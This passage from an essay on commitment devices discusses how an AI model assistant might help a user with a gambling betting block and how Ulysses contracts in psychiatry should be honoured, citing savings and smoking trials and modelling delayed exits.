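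These experiments give an AI good reason to offer commitments but not to impose them, since most people who heard the offers turned them down. They also suggest that a person who asks for a commitment may badly misjudge what kind will work. If the man proposes to pay a £10 fine each time he bets, the assistant should tell him that he may keep losing bets and have to pay the fines too. A block that works would probably be safer.

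### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract is an agreement that a person makes while well, authorising others to treat them during a later episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. It is named after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder may know that when she becomes manic she stops her medication, spends her savings and insists that she has never felt better. While well, she asks her doctor to admit her to hospital the next time this happens, even if she objects.

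The case for honouring the agreement is that she knows what she is deciding about. Unlike Margo, she has been through several episodes, regretted each one and expects to recover from the next. If the doctor overrides her refusal, he is following her judgement about her own life rather than his.

The objection to the contract is that the person in the hospital corridor is saying no. Pettigrew notes that many philosophers think removing an option reduces a person's autonomy, particularly if they would have chosen it. If autonomy belongs to each self, the contract takes some away from the later self, but if it belongs to the person over her whole life, planning around her illness may make her more autonomous. He doesn't settle which view is right. He also criticises a theory on which people must always follow the plans they once thought best, because it gives "the dead hand of the past" too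 much control.

Viganò thinks that a later self may abandon an earlier self's plans if her core principles have changed, and that carrying out plans she no longer shares would be inauthentic. By this standard, whether the contract still binds the woman depends on why she refuses. If she refuses because mania has convinced her that she needs no sleep, her principles may not have changed. If she has come to value her independence more than her stability, and has held this view through months of good health, the contract no longer binds her.

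A refusal can also contain new information. She may say that the drug made her seriously ill last time, which could be true even if she is manic. Somebody therefore has to listen to her reasons before using the contract, and the contract should name that person. The decision is most difficult when she is in the early stages of an episode and still has the capacity to decide. Treating her then might prevent the most damage, but it would override a competent refusal.

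Savings and smoking trials can't show how well these agreements work, because no one in them was forcibly held or medicated and most participants were not ill. Patients' gratitude on leaving hospital isn't enough evidence either, because, as with Bob, the intervention may have changed the values they judge it by. Better evidence would be whether patients treated under a contract signed another one months later, when they were well and free to refuse. The records should also include those who didn't sign again, and how often doctors used a contract against someone who was not having an episode.

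### What to check before binding someone

A request to give up an option can be impulsive. The woman who wanted her brother's photographs destroyed might have said that she wanted never to be able to go back to them, but she would have been speaking an hour after a quarrel. The request for the betting block seems more considered, because the man has asked for one before, has broken several promises to himself, and can describe what happens on Fridays.

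The assistant should therefore check whether the request is stable. It can ask him again on another day, preferably when he hasn't just lost money, since shame also passes. It can also ask whether he would have wanted someone to enforce the block last Friday.

A delay before the six-month block begins would give him time to reconsider, but he could still bet this weekend. The assistant can start a one-week block immediately and begin the six-month one only if he confirms it after the week ends. If he doesn't confirm, he has missed one weekend of betting.

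The commitment should have an end date. John (then Hofmann) warned that savers who had to reach a target amount might have their money tied up indefinitely. A date avoids this. Some savers left their money in after the date they had chosen, which suggests that people who still want a commitment will often continue it. The assistant should ask the man whether he wants to renew the block instead of renewing it automatically.

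A person may also need a partial release. If a saver's car breaks down, she should be able to withdraw the cost of the repair without unlocking the rest of her savings. She and the assistant should agree in advance on how much she can release and for what, because it is easy to treat a temptation as a small exception.

Finally, a commitment needs a way out if circumstances change. The Philippine savings account allowed early withdrawals for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area. After six months, nobody had used these exits. Smokers who had a good reason for not taking the test on time, such as working elsewhere, could get three extra weeks.

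The man shouldn't be able to lift the block himself, but, as with the photo archive, the assistant shouldn't be the only one who can. He could give his sister the power to lift it, provided that she agrees and he can't easily pressure her.

### Whether an exit defeats the commitment

Critics can object that if the man can get out of the betting block, he will do so exactly when it is supposed to hold him, just as Odysseus would have freed himself from the mast if he could have.

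One reply is that the exit can depend on something a craving can't produce, such as a hospital bill. People may still find ways around such a rule. Ashraf and colleagues point out that a saver with a target amount could borrow the missing money for five minutes and then withdraw everything, although they found no evidence that anyone did.

The assistant can also delay release until the craving is likely to have passed. Suppose there is a 20% chance each Friday that he asks for release. If the assistant releases him at once, the chance that the block lasts 26 Fridays is 0.8²⁶, or about 0.3%. If he instead has to repeat the request the following Wednesday morning, when there is only a 2% chance that he still wants release, the weekly chance of release falls to 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. The chance that the block lasts is then 0.996²⁶, or about 90%. These figures assume that his cravings are independent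 from week to week, which they wouldn't be, but the difference is large. If he takes a job that requires him to check betting odds, he will still want access on Wednesday and can have it then.

Some commitments help even though people can leave whenever they like. In *Soft Commitments, Reminders and Academic Performance*, Himmler, Jäckle and Weinschenk (2017) let students sign a non-binding agreement to stay on track for graduation. The offer improved their progress, especially among procrastinators, while reminders alone did not. Ashraf and colleagues describe an American plan in which employees agreed to put part of their future pay rises into their pensions. They could cancel, but most didn't, and participants' savings rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. But resisting a bet may be very different from passing an exam or saving for a pension, so these results don't show that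 a promise would be enough for the man.

The objection is partly right. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an available temptation makes a person worse off even if they resist it, so an exit that opens at once would make his Fridays harder. If the exit opens on Wednesday, he can't bet on Friday, though he may spend the days in between thinking about it.

A delay also has to be longer than the state it guards against. Mania can last for weeks, so five days would do little for the woman with bipolar disorder, but a delay of several months could stop her from refusing treatment when she had a good reason to. A person she chose while she was well should decide whether she can back out, after hearing her reasons and judging whether they are new. An AI can remind that person what she asked for and report what has changed since, but it shouldn't make the decision.
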